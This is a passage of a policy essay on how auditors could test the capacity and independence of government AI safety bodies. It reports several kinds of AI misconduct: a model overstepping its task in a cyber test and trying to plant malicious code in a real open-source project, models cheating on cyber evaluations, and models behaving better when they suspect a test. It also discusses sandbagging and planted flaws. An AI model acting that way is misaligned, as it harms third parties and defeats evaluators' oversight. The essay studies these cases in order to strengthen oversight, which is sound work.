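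The warnings did not have this effect for several reasons, one of which was timing. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA missed the flaws while it was certifying the aircraft in 2015 and 2016. The FAA could hardly have hired staff and redesigned its supervision between the October 2015 audit and the end of that work, although the 2011 audit had left it more time.

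Another reason is that the FAA was slow. In 2021, more than five years after the second audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General said the FAA had taken steps to develop risk-based supervision. The auditors still doubted that the FAA could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. They made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them.

Congress, meanwhile, was pushing the FAA to delegate more. In October 2018, the month of the first crash, President Trump signed a law that encouraged it to do so. Many legislators wanted faster certification so that American manufacturers could compete. An inspector general can recommend closer supervision, but a regulator will find that hard to provide when legislators are pushing it to delegate more.

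Because everyone was found to have followed the process, an auditor who checked only whether the FAA had complied with its own procedures would have found little wrong. An auditor would have learned more by picking one new feature of the aircraft, tracing it from Boeing's first analysis to the final approval, and asking FAA engineers to explain what it did and what would happen if it failed. The same test would work when an AI company evaluates its own model and sends the results to an AI safety body, since that checking is also delegated.

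### What implementation rates measure

Both cases begin with a disaster, which makes them a poor guide to the value of auditing in general. If an audit leads a regulator to fix a fault in time, there is no explosion or crash to investigate. After a disaster, it is also easy to find an old audit that seems to have predicted it, and to forget the many warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

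Auditors usually measure their own effect by the share of their recommendations that governments carry out. The National Audit Office (NAO) made 1,716 recommendations in the six years to March 2025. Government bodies had accepted 96% of them, at least in part, and implemented 69%. A year earlier, the figures were 93% and 60%. The GAO's implementation rate is 77%, but this is not evidence that American agencies are more responsive. The GAO counts only recommendations that agencies have had several years to carry out, whereas the NAO's total includes some from early 2025.

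Neither rate shows how much good the recommendations did. Suppose auditors make 100 recommendations to a drilling regulator, 90 about royalties and ethics and 10 about preventing explosions. If the regulator carries out the first 90 and ignores the rest, its implementation rate will be 90%, but the wells will be no safer.

Auditors can also raise the rate by recommending easier changes. A regulator might have made the change anyway, as the drilling regulator's head start on the findings in *A New Horizon* suggests. And a rate that ignores delay counts a late fix the same as a prompt one. Lips (2026), in *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition*, counts more than 5,300 open GAO recommendations, many over a decade old. In 2024 a House committee called for a pilot scheme to set deadlines for new recommendations. Twenty months later, Lips, who works at a think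 tank that campaigns for changes at the GAO, found no evidence that the pilot had begun.

A low rate is still informative. If a regulator agrees with a recommendation and then does nothing for five years, a legislature has good reason to ask why. A high rate is less useful unless the legislature also knows which recommendations it excludes.

### Estimates of money saved

Auditors also publish estimates of the money they save. The GAO reported $62.7 billion in savings in fiscal year 2025, or $68 for every dollar of its budget, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The National Audit Office claims £2.6 billion for 2025, or £24 for every pound it spent.

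These estimates depend on what would have happened without the audit. In one of the NAO's examples, the government used advice the NAO had published on preventing fraud in emergency schemes when it helped people with their energy bills between 2022 and 2024. Fraud and error came to an estimated 0.7% of payments, compared with 4.6% in grant schemes for businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The NAO valued its contribution at £443 million, based on what the losses might have been at a similar rate to the COVID-19 schemes.

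The NAO acknowledges that it cannot compare the schemes precisely. Helping households with their energy bills may be less open to fraud than giving grants to businesses, in which case the losses would have been fairly low even without the NAO's advice. Lips wants the GAO to publish its estimates in full so that others can check them.

Even accurate savings figures would be a poor measure of how well a regulator prevents rare disasters. A better test of a dangerous AI model might save no public money. If auditors chose their subjects by expected savings, they would repeat the pattern at MMS, where they examined royalties in detail and drilling much less closely.

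### Research on the effects of audits

Academic research on performance audits is limited. *The Impact of Performance Audits* (Van Loocke and Put, 2011) reviewed it and found that audits often lead to changes, though their effects vary widely. Much of the evidence comes from the rates at which audit recommendations are implemented or from the opinions of auditors and officials. The NAO's own survey has the same limitation. In 2025-26, 72% of senior officials in the bodies it audits agreed that the NAO helps bring about beneficial change. These officials are well placed to notice changes, but they also have to work with the NAO again, which may influence their answers.

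Experiments provide stronger evidence, though mostly about corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken described a trial in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Some villages learned beforehand that auditors would examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each one should have cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

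Brazil chose which local governments to audit by public lottery. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared places that had already been audited with places that had not. They estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, probably because local politicians came to expect legal consequences.

These studies show that audits can change behaviour, and they are much better evidence than an implementation rate of what would have happened without the audit. But a regulator is harder to audit than a road, where engineers could measure the sand and gravel. The threat of an audit can also deter officials from stealing, which they know is wrong, but it cannot correct a mistake that honest staff don't know they have made, as when FAA staff misunderstood MCAS.

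Performance audits seem to work best when the fault is easy to see and the remedy is obvious. The Niskanen Center cites a 2014 audit of a telephone hotline for homeless American veterans, which found that 27% of calls went to an answering machine and that thousands of callers never received follow-up help. The Department of Veterans Affairs reportedly got rid of the machine and rearranged staff schedules to cover the busiest times. It is much easier to check whether a person answers the telephone than whether a regulator would notice a new kind of danger.

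### Whether audit rewards what can be checked

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a more fundamental criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors can rarely observe the quality of an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling quality, such as procedures, records and signatures. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever auditors can check.

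Power described two ways audits can go wrong. In "decoupling", staff prepare paperwork for the auditors and otherwise carry on as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work itself, and staff spend their time on what is easy to document instead of what is useful. In both cases the audit may reassure the public without making anyone safer.

Colonisation leads to goal displacement, in which people pursue a measure of success at the expense of the goal. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz describe a clear example from Chile in *Distortion by Audit*. Auditors checked whether public bodies had followed purchasing rules. An auction involves more steps than awarding a contract directly to a chosen supplier, so it gives auditors more chances to find a mistake. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly. The auditors were supposed to protect fair purchasing,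 but they discouraged officials from using the more competitive method.

The Niskanen Center similarly argues that American auditors pay too much attention to compliance and failure. It retells the story of a patient with a broken foot who drove to a veterans' hospital and phoned from ten feet outside the door to ask for help getting in. The hospital followed the correct procedure, which was to refuse and tell him to call an ambulance. The story shows how a rule can defeat its purpose, but not that auditors were responsible for the rule. The Chilean study is much better evidence because it measured what public bodies did after an audit.

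Power's argument also fits part of the 737 MAX case. Boeing and the FAA had completed the established process, and the records would have satisfied a compliance check. But the auditors did not cause the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS. In 2015 they had criticised the FAA for failing to concentrate on the greatest risks, which was a request for more judgement rather than more paperwork.

Auditors have a good answer to Power's criticism because they can question useless procedures as well as enforce them. The GAO did this in 2017 when it criticised pathogen inspectors for counting vials. In March 2026 the head of the National Audit Office, the chancellor and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote to government departments to encourage innovation. They accepted that greater risks may be justified if departments set limits and learn quickly from mistakes. The letter is only a statement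 of intent, and officials will believe it once a sensible experiment has failed and the committee has not humiliated them for it.

Auditors can also point out that some work does need strict rules. The Niskanen Center, which supports auditing despite its own criticisms of it, borrows a distinction from nuclear submarines. In its account, crew members at the back, with the missiles, must follow procedure exactly, while those steering at the front need freedom to respond to what they meet.

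An AI safety body does both kinds of work. If it holds a copy of an unreleased model, its staff should always follow the security rules, and an auditor should report every lapse. Designing tests requires more freedom. Suppose a tester abandons the approved script and tries something new because she suspects that the model has recognised a standard test and is behaving unusually well. An auditor who records this only as a breach of procedure will teach her colleagues to stick to the script. The auditor should ask why she changed the test, whether she recorded what she did, and whether the new version revealed anything the old one had missed.

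## How could an auditor test an AI safety body's technical capacity?

An AI safety body's technical capacity depends on its inputs and on its staff's skill in using them to find dangers. The inputs are staff, money, computing power, access to models, and enough time before a model's release. Auditors tend to measure inputs, as they did in the American audits of cars, reactors and pathogen research, because payroll and accounts already record them.

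Inputs, such as staff expertise, are still worth measuring first. If a body has no biologists, an auditor can conclude without an elaborate test that the body would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Staff and money

In June 2026 UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its technical team had just passed 30 researchers in May 2024, according to the institute's blog. The American CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British figure, ABC News reported in November. Published figures for the American budget differ, and searches up to early December 2026 found no appropriations document that settles the matter and no current figures for the EU AI Office.

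| Body | Funding per year | Technical staff | How it gets models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million | More than 100 | Companies' consent |
| CAISSI | $10 million (press report) | No current figure found | Companies' consent |
| EU AI Office | No current figure found | No current figure found | Legal power to evaluate models |

An auditor with access to NIST's accounts could quickly establish CAISI's budget. The auditor should also ask whether other parts of NIST, or other agencies, lend the centre staff and computers, because it would then have more resources than its budget suggests. For the EU AI Office, the most useful figure would be the number of people who can test a general-purpose model, since the office has many other duties.

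An auditor should count technical staff separately for each risk the body covers, because a total can hide a shortage in one specialty. A body with 100 technical staff might have only two people who can judge biological risks, and if one resigned during a test, the other would have nobody to check their work.

Pay affects who joins and who stays. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. An auditor could check this by asking how many candidates turn down job offers, how many recruits leave within two years, and where they go. Movement between UK AISI and AI companies also raises questions about the institute's independence.

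CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its scientists may have carried on testing without a permanent director, so an auditor would need to find out whether the centre stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

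Britain's institute has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont was interim director in June, and by September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) was writing to Henry de Zoete as director. The government was also setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned in July that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of the most advanced models to appear, Computer Weekly reported.

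### What the GAO found at the Pentagon

An auditor can learn a lot by comparing the number of posts a body has filled with the number it is authorised to fill. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a GAO audit of the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. However good those three people are, they almost certainly can't do everything the office's designers intended.

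An auditor cannot tell from the count why the posts were empty. Higher pay might help if the office could not attract qualified candidates, but it would not if the department had frozen hiring. Even ten filled posts might be too few, because the authorised number reflects what managers asked for and could afford, which may be less than the work requires.

The Pentagon has also struggled with the more basic task of identifying its AI staff, and it can't reliably say how many more it needs without knowing who they are. In an earlier audit, the GAO recommended that it make someone responsible for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in August 2026.

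Staffing figures can also go out of date within months. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the Defense News article *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. An auditor should date every staffing figure and recheck it just before publishing.

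### Access, time and computing power

UK AISI's reliance on companies' consent became a problem in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days but that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

The interruption was partly outside UK AISI's control, but an auditor could ask whether anyone had planned for one. DSIT's annual report (2026), from the department that contains the institute, lists ten principal risks as of March 2026. They include the failure of a university and outages of public websites, but not the loss of access to AI models. The institute may have kept its own list of risks, which an auditor should ask to see.

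The same annual report credits UK AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. To interpret that number, an auditor would need to know, for each model:

- when the institute received it and when the company released it
- whether the company changed it in between
- which safeguards the testers could switch off
- how much computing power they used

Computing power affects the results of tests as well as how many can be run. A model often does better on a hard problem if it can take more steps and make more attempts, each of which costs money. The institute found that raising its usual limits changed the capability it measured. It warned that cheap tests may understate the danger and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

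Suppose a model solves 4 of 20 hacking tasks when testers spend £100 on each, and 9 of 20 when they spend £1,000. A body that can afford only the cheaper test would report a 20% success rate, but a criminal gang that spent £1,000 per task would get 45%. An auditor should ask whether the score was still rising with spending when the testers stopped. If it was, the body should report the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

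UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but that figure does not measure how much time the institute gets on them. An auditor would learn more from the hours the institute used and from any tests it shortened or cancelled because it could not get enough computing time.

### Repeating some of the body's tests

None of these inputs shows whether the testers are any good, and none of the 12 main indicators the British government publishes for DSIT measures that either. The indicators include broadband coverage and business use of AI. The only one under the heading that covers UK AISI is the percentage of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content or behaviour online.

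An auditor could begin by having an outside team repeat some of the body's tests. UK AISI has made this easier by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for free and publishing its methods for some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes methods for testing whether models behave as their developers intend. An outside team could repeat the institute's tests of open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking any company for access.

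For other models the team would need the company's consent, and the company might no longer have the same version running. The auditor's experts could then reread the transcripts, which record everything the model did during a test, and might find that the testers had misread a result. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test and nobody notices, the testers will overestimate its hacking ability.

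An auditor's chance of finding serious errors depends heavily on how many evaluations it samples. Suppose a body has completed 30 evaluations, 3 of which contain a serious error. If the auditor picks 5 at random, it has a 57% chance of missing all three. If it picks 10, the chance falls to 28%.

Test results also depend on chance, because a model may behave differently each time. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. If each run independently had a 9 in 43 chance of this, an outside team that repeated the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no such actions. The team could then wrongly accuse the institute of inventing a problem, when the team had run the test too few times to see it.

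The auditor should sample from all the body's records, not only those the body considers relevant, because the body may wrongly exclude some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such an error. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had left out because it didn't realise those tests had internet access. Staff noticed the omission while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

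### Comparing the body's findings with other evidence

If several evaluators test the same model, the auditor can compare their findings and examine any disagreements, though a disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is right. The GAO, for example, obtained information useful to terrorists when it tested four companies' chatbots, and it can compare those results with CAISI's on the same danger.

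One evaluator's result can corroborate another's only if they worked separately. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and concluded that it trailed the leading American models. They may well be right, but their agreement doesn't independently confirm the finding, because any mistake in the shared test would affect both.

The July test of Claude Mythos 5 led to a better comparison. UK AISI and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published separate analyses on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. Anthropic had an interest in a milder conclusion, so its agreement on this point is good evidence that UK AISI described the behaviour correctly.

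They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The reason might be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave badly once customers start using it. An auditor could ask independent experts which explanation the evidence supports, and whether the institute had claimed more than it could show.

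Later incidents provide another check. Suppose a body reports that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are strong, and two weeks after release a student gets around them in an afternoon. The auditor should pull the file and find out what happened:

- The testers may have tried the same approach and wrongly concluded that it failed, which would be a failure of skill.
- They may have run out of time because the company gave them the model late.
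- The company may have changed the safeguards after the test.
- The testers may have found the weakness and told the company, which released the model anyway.

Only the first clearly counts against the testers. A single miss is weak evidence, so the auditor should also count the weaknesses the body found.

Warnings that don't come true are harder to judge. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. If nobody ever sees the model do this in ordinary use, the institute may have exaggerated the danger, or OpenAI may have fixed the problem because of the warning. To find out which, an auditor would have to ask OpenAI what it changed.

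### Expert review

Experts can also judge whether a test makes sense before anyone repeats it. The GAO similarly gathered 18 experts to discuss pathogen regulation. An auditor could give several experts the same evaluation from an AI safety body, with the body's conclusions removed, and ask each separately what the evidence shows. If most reach a much weaker conclusion than the body did, the body may be overstating its results.

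Outside reviewers have already assessed some of UK AISI's research, including its study of how well AI can persuade people, which *Science* published. But journal reviewers see only what an institute chooses to submit, and its confidential evaluations of unreleased models may be much worse than its published work.

The reviewers would need standards to judge the work against. In July 2026 an international network of ten institutes and governments, including the UK, the US and the EU, finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An auditor could take audit criteria from this guidance, but should do so with some caution because the members wrote standards for their own work.

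Independent reviewers could be hard to find, because many people who understand these tests work for AI companies and others may depend on the institute for money. UK AISI has more than £15 million to give in research grants, and in February 2026 a programme it runs with partners announced funding for 60 projects. An auditor should ask every reviewer about past, current and pending grants, as well as jobs and shares.

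Giving reviewers access to an unreleased model also creates a security risk. A report on secure access for outside evaluators by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank (RUSI, 2026), found that access varies enormously between companies and countries, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Reviewers could answer most questions about a test's design by reading the transcripts in a secure room, without using the model.

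### Planting known flaws

The most direct test of skill is to plant flaws in some models and see how many the testers find. It could work like this:

1. An outside team alters several models, giving each a known flaw. One model's safeguards might fail when the user writes in Portuguese. Another might deliberately do badly on chemistry questions, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. The team mixes these with models it has not altered.
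3. The body tests them all with its usual staff, time and budget, without knowing which ones have flaws.
4. The outside team compares the body's findings with its own list.

The flaws can be harmless. To test a safeguard, the outside team could have the model protect an invented recipe instead of real instructions for a weapon.

If the testers find 8 of 10 planted flaws, their detection rate appears to be 80%, but 10 is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true detection rates that could plausibly have produced this result, is about 44% to 97%. A team that finds only half of such flaws in the long run would still find 8 or more out of 10 about 5% of the time. If the testers find 40 of 50 flaws, the rate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 66% to 90%.

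A test with 10 flaws can therefore expose a very bad team but can't show whether a decent one meets a precise standard. If the testers found only 2 of the 10, the confidence interval would be about 3% to 56%, and a legislature would have good reason to worry. If they found 8, there still wouldn't be enough evidence to say they had met a target of 75%.

The unaltered models show how often the testers raise false alarms. A team that reported a safeguard failure in every model would find every planted failure, but its warnings would be useless. If the testers find flaws in 8 of the 10 altered models and report similar flaws in 6 of 10 unaltered ones, they are barely distinguishing between them. Before drawing that conclusion, the outside team would have to check that those 6 reports were wrong, because an unaltered model may have real flaws that nobody knew about.

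Cost is the main objection. UK AISI has tested only a few dozen advanced models, so testing 50 more for an auditor would be impractical. The outside team could instead put five flaws in each of 10 models, but the results would be less informative than 50 separate tests. Testers who misunderstand one model may miss all five of its flaws, so the true interval would probably be wider than 66% to 90%.

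The institute already has relevant experience. In December 2025 it published the results of an "auditing game", an exercise in which one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it, comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging. This was research on the methods, so it does not show how often the institute's ordinary evaluations would catch a sandbagging model. Measuring that would require someone outside the institute to plant the flaws and keep the list of them.

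However much money it has, the outside team can plant only flaws it has thought of, and the worst flaw in a new model may be one that nobody has imagined. The auditor should also vary the planted flaws each year, because testers may otherwise learn to look for the previous year's flaws.

### Testing without causing harm

Testers can also put people at risk. To find out how much a model could help an attacker, they often switch off some safeguards and give the model the tools an attacker would have. This went wrong at UK AISI in July 2026.

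According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The model was Claude Mythos 5 in nine of these runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

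The institute had deliberately given the models open internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

An auditor should credit the institute for that hour but not for the three days before it. Staff responded quickly once they knew, and the institute published an account a week later. But its own safeguards did not stop the malicious code, and the institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

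A lack of technical skill does not seem to have been the main cause, since the institute already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. It had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk for this kind of test, and admitted that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had some warning, having reported in April that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite countermeasures. An auditor should ask who saw that result and whether it led anyone to review the other tests.

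The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An auditor could check each change:

| Safeguard | The problem in July | What UK AISI promised | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
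| Internet access | Open by default in this kind of test | Staff must justify access, and controls limit what a model can reach | Read the justification for every test since October that had access |
| Monitoring | General monitoring raised the alarm afterwards | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test | Stage a harmless breach without warning and time the response |
| Test design | Some runs gave the model wrong instructions, so that it thought the task impossible | Checks that each task is correct and solvable | Have outside experts attempt a sample of the tasks |

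The staged breach would be the most useful of these checks, because a written procedure can look excellent even if the alarm goes to someone who is away.

An auditor could take criteria from *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency. It advises testers to work out in advance how a model could misuse its access, to limit the model's permissions, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. UK AISI (2026) similarly wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The Australian guidance came out in November, so an auditor could fairly apply it to tests run since then, but not to the July test.

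The institute also studied the model's behaviour by recreating the test in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real, and that other companies' models had similar problems. This research is useful and suggests that the institute can learn from a failure, but it does not show that the new safeguards work.

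In August, UK AISI was also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and planning an independent review by METR. Anthropic's experience suggests that an auditor should check which records the search covered as well as what it found.

An auditor should avoid punishing the institute for publishing its incidents. If every published incident counts as proof of incompetence, other bodies will publish fewer, and a body that never looks for incidents will appear safest. A fault that recurred after the institute had reported fixing it would be much stronger evidence of incompetence.

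## How could an auditor test whether an AI safety body is independent?

A body with excellent testers can still mislead the public if someone else controls what it tests or publishes. An AI company might threaten to withhold its next model, or a minister might tell the director to hold back a report. An auditor needs to test for these pressures separately, because a body can resist one and give in to the other. For instance, an institute whose minister dislikes a company might criticise that company freely but never criticise the government's own use of AI.

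A safety body's legal independence depends on who appoints and dismisses its director, sets its budget and approves its publications. UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office are all weak by this measure, since each belongs to a government department or, in the EU's case, to the Commission. How independent a body is in practice depends on what happens when a finding is unwelcome. A body with strong legal protection may still censor itself to keep companies friendly, and one with none may publish awkward results for years because nobody interferes.

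American law may also protect agencies' independence less than it used to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerns the president's power to dismiss members of a regulatory commission. If the federation is right, making CAISSI an independent commission would protect it less than it would have a few years ago, and an auditor would have to rely more on evidence of how it operates in practice.

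### How companies could influence their testers

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers take up) in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned lobbying and other advocacy in 13, control over the information policymakers receive in nine, and officials' deference to people with high status in seven.

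Those numbers show what worried the experts but don't measure how often capture happens. The study was about AI policy in general, so an auditor has to work out what each kind of influence would look like in a body that tests models.

The most obvious way a company can influence a safety body is by controlling access to its models. Suppose an institute has found a serious weakness in a company's latest model and is deciding how bluntly to describe it. The company plans to launch another model in two months and does not have to share it with the institute. Even without a threat, the institute's managers can see that a harsh report might lose them access to the new model. The Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by outside assessors they choose. This complaint partly applies to government institutes too, although it overlooks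 them, because companies decide whether an institute that relies on voluntary access can test their models. The EU AI Office is better placed because it can demand access.

A company can also influence a safety body less visibly, through its expertise. When testers see a strange result, the people best able to explain it are often the engineers who built the model. The engineers may be right that the result is harmless, but the testers need some way to check. The FAA had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing to assess the 737 MAX. A company can also influence what gets tested by persuading testers that one danger deserves attention and another is far-fetched.

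Staff also move between the companies and the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and that one of CAISI's short-lived directors came from Anthropic. A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to do the job. A tester who hopes to join one of these companies soon may be a more serious risk than one who used to work there.

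Companies also sometimes lobby for the bodies that test them. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. This is weak evidence of capture, because OpenAI may want competent testing, may prefer a well-funded voluntary institute to a regulator that could fine it, or both.

### What the bodies have disclosed

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

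The announcement disappeared within a week. The page showed an error message on the afternoon of 11 May, and the link later led to the centre's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer reports that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. An auditor should ask who ordered the removal and whether a company requested it, though the removal does not show that the agreements changed.

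The British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They are voluntary and describe cooperation in general terms, so a reader cannot tell from them what would happen if UK AISI found something embarrassing.

The easiest conflict rules to find cover government staff in general. American officials may not work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. They must also normally avoid matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. These rules are sensible but predate AI testing. A former employee of an AI company may own shares in it worth far more than a government salary, so an auditor should check whether recruits sold such shares or avoided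 work on that company's models.

### Testing for influence by companies

An auditor should start with the contracts. Most terms that could let a company influence a report also have a legitimate purpose.

| Term to look for | Why a company might reasonably want it | How it could weaken the body |
|---|---|---|
| The company sees drafts | To correct errors and fix a flaw before criminals read about it | The company can press for a milder conclusion |
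| Results stay confidential | To protect trade secrets | The legislature may never learn of a serious danger |
| Either side can end the agreement at any time | The arrangement is voluntary | A harsh report may cost the body its access |
| The company limits what testers may examine | To protect unreleased products | It can steer testers away from a weak point |

The auditor should then find out how the parties have used each term. A company may never have used its right to delay publication, and a company without that right may still get a delay by making a telephone call.

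Comparing drafts of a safety body's reports is a good way to test its independence. The auditor would collect the draft that testers wrote before the company saw it, the company's comments and the final version, then sort the changes by type. Suppose the body accepted 40 of the 60 changes a company requested. If 30 corrected facts, 8 removed details that would help an attacker and 2 changed "serious" to "moderate" without new evidence, the auditor should concentrate on those last 2. A body that accepted only five changes could be less independent if all five softened its conclusions.

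Banning companies from commenting on draft findings would lead to more mistakes. The GAO also shows its drafts to the agencies it audits. An institute could publish a company's objections beside the finding, so that readers can see who argued for what, and leave out only the details that would help an attacker.

The auditor would also want to check the records of everyone who left in the past three years to learn where they went, whose models they had tested and when they began talking to their new employer. Suppose 40 technical staff left and 15 of them joined AI companies. That may only show that AI companies hire people who understand AI. But if 6 of the 15 had tested their future employer's models in their last six months, and 2 of those 6 kept testing them after job talks began, those two cases deserve a proper investigation. The auditor could have outside experts reread the evaluations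 those two people worked on.

Finally, the auditor could compare how often the body reports serious weaknesses in each company's models. Suppose it has tested ten models from a company that always gives early access and ten from a company that is often difficult. It reports a serious weakness in three of the first company's models and seven of the second's. The gap could be due to favouritism, but the first company may also build safer models. And if the true rate were the same for both companies, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

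The auditor can get better evidence by removing the companies' names from the test records and asking outside experts to grade each weakness. If the institute graded the friendly company's weaknesses as less serious than other companies' weaknesses, but the experts grade them as equally serious, the difference would be hard to explain without favouritism. The method is imperfect because experts may recognise a model from its style.

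An auditor could also look for evidence of independence in what AI companies publish. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISSI found. But the companies chose what to list, so they may have left out weaknesses that CAISSI found. CAISSI may also have found fewer because it is much smaller than UK AISI. An auditor with access to CAISSI's files could compare what CAISSI told each company with what the company later published.

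### What stopped at CAISSI in 2026

The White House became more involved in running CAISI in the spring of 2026. Reuters reported in October that, according to a senior Commerce Department official cited by The Information, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre's new director, Collin Burns, was fired around April, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer.

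On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally, and two people familiar with its work later told Transformer that its testing and research had continued.

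In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) released a letter in which the Republican senator asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The centre did publish more reports on Chinese models:

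- On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had finished the work on 8 July.
- On 23 July it published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI.
- On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, a date given by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

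NIST's news list also includes later guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users. ABC News's claim in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

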